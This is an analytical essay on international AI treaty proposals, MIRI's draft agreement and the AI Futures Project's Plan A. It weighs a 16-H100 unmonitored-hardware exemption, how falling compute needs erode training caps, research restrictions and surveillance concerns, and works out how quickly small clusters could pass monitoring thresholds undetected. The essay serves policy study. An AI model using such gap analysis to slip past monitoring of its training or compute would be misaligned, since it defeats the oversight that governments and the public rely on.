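The measures listed for the other three proposals would do little about a model already on someone's disk. Licensing comes closest, since a government could require a licence to run a powerful model, but this wouldn't help inspectors find people who ignored the requirement. Chips that need a licence to operate might help, but they wouldn't stop people from running the model on older hardware.

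### What 16 H100s can do

MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Larger groups of chips would have to move to declared sites within 120 days. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits a second. Owners of smaller groups could not pool them, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training.

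An H100 running at 40% efficiency performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, so 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10^15. They would reach the draft's lowest threshold after

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or about 18 days. MIRI's own estimate is 7.3 days, because it assumes 50% efficiency and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit.

| Work on 16 H100s | FLOP | Time at 16 bits and 40% efficiency | Time on MIRI's assumptions |
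|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning V4 Pro on 100 million tokens | 3 × 10^19 | 1.3 hours | 32 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems | 6 × 10^20 | 26 hours | 11 hours |
| Reaching the monitoring threshold | 10^22 | 18 days | 7 days |
| Reaching the post-training cap | 10^23 | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Reaching the ban on all training | 10^24 | 5 years | 2 years |
| Repeating V4 Pro's pretraining | 9.4 × 10^24 | 47 years | 19 years |

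The exemption therefore works well against someone trying to build a new frontier model on one small cluster, but it is less effective for the two lower limits. An owner could pass the monitoring threshold in less than three weeks and the post-training cap in six months, and no inspector would be on site to detect either violation.

Most fine-tuning would be legal. Under the monitoring threshold, someone could fine-tune V4 Pro on up to 34 billion tokens without reporting it. That is more than 100 times the 300 million tokens of dangerous biology text that Kyle O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models. A larger project, such as the post-training that produced DeepSeek's R1, would take 16 H100s about a year.

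The limit is also based only on how fast chips calculate. MIRI's argument that memory matters less than speed is reasonable for training, but running a large open model depends mainly on memory. Sixteen H200s count as only 16 H100-equivalents but can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, so the exemption is just large enough for one of the largest models anyone can download. At the speeds Nodul measured, the same chips could instead run 240 coding agents on the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

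Lowering the limit would help only a little. MIRI suggests the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, but eight H200s can run V4 Pro at 4 bits, and two can run V4.1 Flash. MIRI also expects that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and it chose 16 as the limit partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce.

### The case for accepting the exemption

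The strongest defence of the exemption is that small clusters are not the main concern of these treaties. MIRI and the AI Futures Project mainly want to prevent humanity from losing control of a system far more capable than today's. With current algorithms, building one would take vastly more compute than 16 H100s can provide. A cluster of that size, running at 40% efficiency, would need almost 500 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. MIRI therefore thinks that any training people could realistically finish on it probably poses minimal risk, provided that the treaty also restricts research.

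A ban on using public models would also be very hard to enforce, because copies are already in private hands. Earlier treaties made similar compromises. MIRI notes that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union continued to develop new warheads through underground tests for decades, but the treaty ended their tests in the atmosphere, which had spread radioactive fallout around the world.

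Another reason to leave small-scale use unverified is liberty, since a government enforcing a rule on it would need to know which programs people run on their own computers. MIRI set its limit high enough that ordinary people would be unlikely to break it. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and few individuals owned that many. Connections of 25 gigabits are also rare outside data centres.

The price of hardware may not keep hobbyists below the limit for long. According to Astral Codex Ten, the cost of a given amount of computing speed falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, 16 H100-equivalents would cost about $84,000 after five years. More individuals could then cross the limit, and more criminal groups could afford hardware just below it. MIRI proposes slowing this trend by banning research into more efficient AI chips.

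### The case against it

These arguments are weaker if the treaty is also meant to prevent misuse. A terrorist group only needs to obtain a model that is good enough for an attack, even if others have better ones. MIRI warns that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may make attacks cheap and defence infeasible. It also expects a period in which AI can attack computer networks before anyone has used AI to secure them.

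MIRI's draft agreement focuses on training because checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is misusing an existing one. MIRI accepts that this would not be enough if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running. An agreement would then have to control inference as well, which MIRI says would require more invasive measures. In August 2025, MIRI judged that existing models did not clearly seem capable of contributing substantially to the creation of superintelligence.

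That judgement needs regular review, because open models have kept improving. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten predicted that they would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models within 6 to 12 months if trends held. The US government had temporarily banned Fable over fears that hackers and terrorists would use it, and Anthropic was voluntarily keeping Mythos from the public. If an equally capable open model appeared before a treaty took effect and was small enough to fit on exempt hardware, people could legally run it there.

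Plan A's supporters have debated how much its ban on new open models would help. In comments on the online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one reader predicted that, without the ban, terrorists would engineer pandemics. A Plan A author replied that this would probably happen eventually, but better defences in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. Plan A would leave any dangerous models released before 2030 in circulation, so the world would depend on the same defences against them.

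### How long a cap lasts

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed cap gradually permits more capable models. Suppose a dangerous capability takes M times as much compute as the cap allows, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. The cap then prevents the capability for

t = log M / log r

years. For example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today is a hundredfold above MIRI's ban and 10,000-fold above the threshold at which monitoring begins.

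| Fall in compute needed each year | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The threefold rate comes from a study of language models by Ho and colleagues (2024), which MIRI cites. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, and the hundredfold margin would last about 2.8 to 7.8 years.

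The other three rates are assumptions that show how sensitive the result is to the rate. A sixfold fall is slightly above Ho and colleagues' range, and the 16-fold and 60-fold rates are far outside it. But their data end in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Astral Codex Ten reports that the price of AI output falls about 40-fold a year. This is only weak evidence for a similar fall in training compute, because prices also depend on chip costs, model sizes and competition.

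Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. MIRI is particularly concerned about a future method that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference. Such a method could make existing open models dangerous on exempt hardware, perhaps with little warning.

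To offset steady progress, the parties would have to keep lowering both the cap and the limit on unmonitored chips. At the threefold annual rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. Soon after, ordinary consumer hardware would begin to exceed the limit. MIRI therefore thinks any verification system that wasn't draconian would last only a few years if research continued as before.

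Each reduction would also need political approval to last. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. This allows a quick response to a breakthrough, but the United States and China would then both have to approve the change, so either government could restore the old limit by refusing.

Plan A has less formal procedures. The critic points to a scene in which a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban the technique, their Chinese counterparts disagree, and the two presidents settle the matter through bargaining and threats. The critic argues that governments are unlikely to sign an agreement without clearer rules for disputes. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better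 proposal. That flexibility could cause problems if the parties had to renegotiate the cap every year or two.

### MIRI's case for restricting research

MIRI would restrict research so that its cap on training compute stays effective for longer. It expects ordinary progress to steadily reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, and warns that a breakthrough could reduce it suddenly or that researchers might discover an alternative to deep learning that needs far fewer chips. A cap on FLOP would do little to prevent a dangerous system that needed hardly any compute.

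The restrictions would cover:

- methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper to train
- ways to train models outside monitored sites, including across scattered machines
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better chip manufacturing and more efficient AI chips

A treaty body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities. A hospital could therefore fine-tune an open model to read scans, but its engineers might break the rules if they invented a much more efficient way to fine-tune any model.

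Governments have tried to control knowledge like this before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech. A less coercive example is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work.

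American and Chinese officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring where some of them worked, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. That is a manageable number to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

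MIRI acknowledges that a secret effort to develop a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The exempt 16 H100s would also be enough to test many ideas for better fine-tuning. The research restrictions, much like the training cap they protect, would therefore be hard to verify for small-scale work.

Restrictions on research could still be useful without catching every violator. Most researchers want legal, paid work, and MIRI expects that removing funding and publication would discourage many of them. If the restrictions reduced the annual improvement in efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, the hundredfold margin would last about 11 years instead of four. Nobody knows whether they would work that well, and they would have a major drawback, because they would also slow the efficiency gains that make AI cheaper for hospitals, schools and small businesses.

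Plan A would instead try to slow some dangerous research but make AI companies publish their methods. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance, and to have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories.

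One Plan A author called this criticism overstated, because the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The author added that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another reader pointed out that secrecy could be dangerous too, because if only the two governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing.

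The disagreement depends partly on whether small groups can make major advances. One commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but gave no evidence. If that is right, publishing research does little to help someone with 16 H100s; otherwise, Plan A's openness would quickly spread efficient methods to people whom inspectors can't monitor.

### Whether Plan A amounts to mass surveillance

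After the AI Futures Project published Plan A, several critics said it would create a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some writing to the plan, replied that the rules would mostly affect chip factories, large buyers and data centres. Its essay on chip regulation estimates that the chip industry would move from roughly average regulation into the most heavily regulated 5% of American industries. The author accepts that this would bring more paperwork and perhaps slightly higher chip prices.

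The essay also argues that the ban on new open models wouldn't require searching private computers. Most open models come from a few Chinese companies, and their government could tell them to stop training new ones. People could keep the models they had but wouldn't get new ones, which the author considers a real loss of freedom.

Leaving small-scale use unverified is a good answer to the fear that officials would inspect laptops. The critique of Plan A raises a different problem, which is that governments would have physical access, inside data centres, to the unencrypted questions and answers of most AI services. The critic expects businesses, political campaigns and private individuals to rely on AI for nearly everything, so this access could expose most of a society's important decisions.

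Plan A includes zero data retention, a protection under which a service keeps no record of its users' conversations. But the critic notes that the plan would limit how much computing power could be used for services with this protection.

| Protection | Worldwide limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 |
| Zero data retention with a certain probability | 100 million |
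| No such protection | 100 billion |

The strictest protection would therefore apply to at most a millionth as much computing power as the unprotected category. The critic also finds few mechanisms to stop governments from keeping Plan A's monitoring while quietly abandoning its privacy rules.

The plan's defenders reply that this danger already exists, because companies can read many conversations with their chatbots and governments can demand records. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a user who killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the user's account over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to contact the authorities. A Plan A author adds that the alternatives would produce fewer leading AI companies in fewer countries, which would make it easier for governments and companies to abuse their power.

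Another commenter points out that a government normally needs a reason to suspect wrongdoing before it can demand a company's records, whereas a physical connection could let it read data without asking the company. Plan A would be much less intrusive if the governments used isolated computers that release only a verdict, as in Cankaya's design, and let independent experts examine those computers.

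Open models matter to this argument because a person or company can run them without sending data to an outside service. The critic compares them to strong encryption, which most people don't use deliberately but which gives everyone an alternative if their government becomes abusive. The small clusters that a treaty leaves unmonitored would therefore protect privacy as well as hide violations. If Plan A banned new open models, this protection would weaken as the existing ones became outdated.

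The two sides may be able to compromise. A Plan A co-author said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open models and with much wider use of zero data retention. These changes would address much of the privacy objection, but new open models would keep making exempt hardware more dangerous.

### If consumer hardware keeps growing

Plan A exempts phones and laptops based on an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's devices. That percentage assumes roughly today's total. After a production boom, the same number of devices would be a smaller share, and a government or company might be able to gather enough of them without attracting attention.

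This is why the plan would have governments issue tradable permits or require redesigned chips if production were on course to double. Astral Codex Ten adds that manufacturers could make unlimited numbers of devices whose chips can't train AI. Buyers would pay more for ordinary devices until the redesigned ones were ready, but wouldn't need a licence.

If manufacturers redesigned laptops and other devices so that they couldn't train AI models, the devices might still run models their owners had downloaded. Devices sold before the redesign would keep all their abilities. Manufacturers would also have to prevent training without disabling games, video editing and scientific software, which use much of the same arithmetic.

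Gaming cards are the hardest consumer products to exempt. Some can handle demanding AI work and are largely exempt from American export controls, so buyers could use them in place of data-centre chips, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's report *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* MIRI's draft addresses this by counting total computing speed, whatever the chips were made for. A room full of gaming cards would need monitoring if their combined speed exceeded that of 16 H100s, but a single card would remain exempt.
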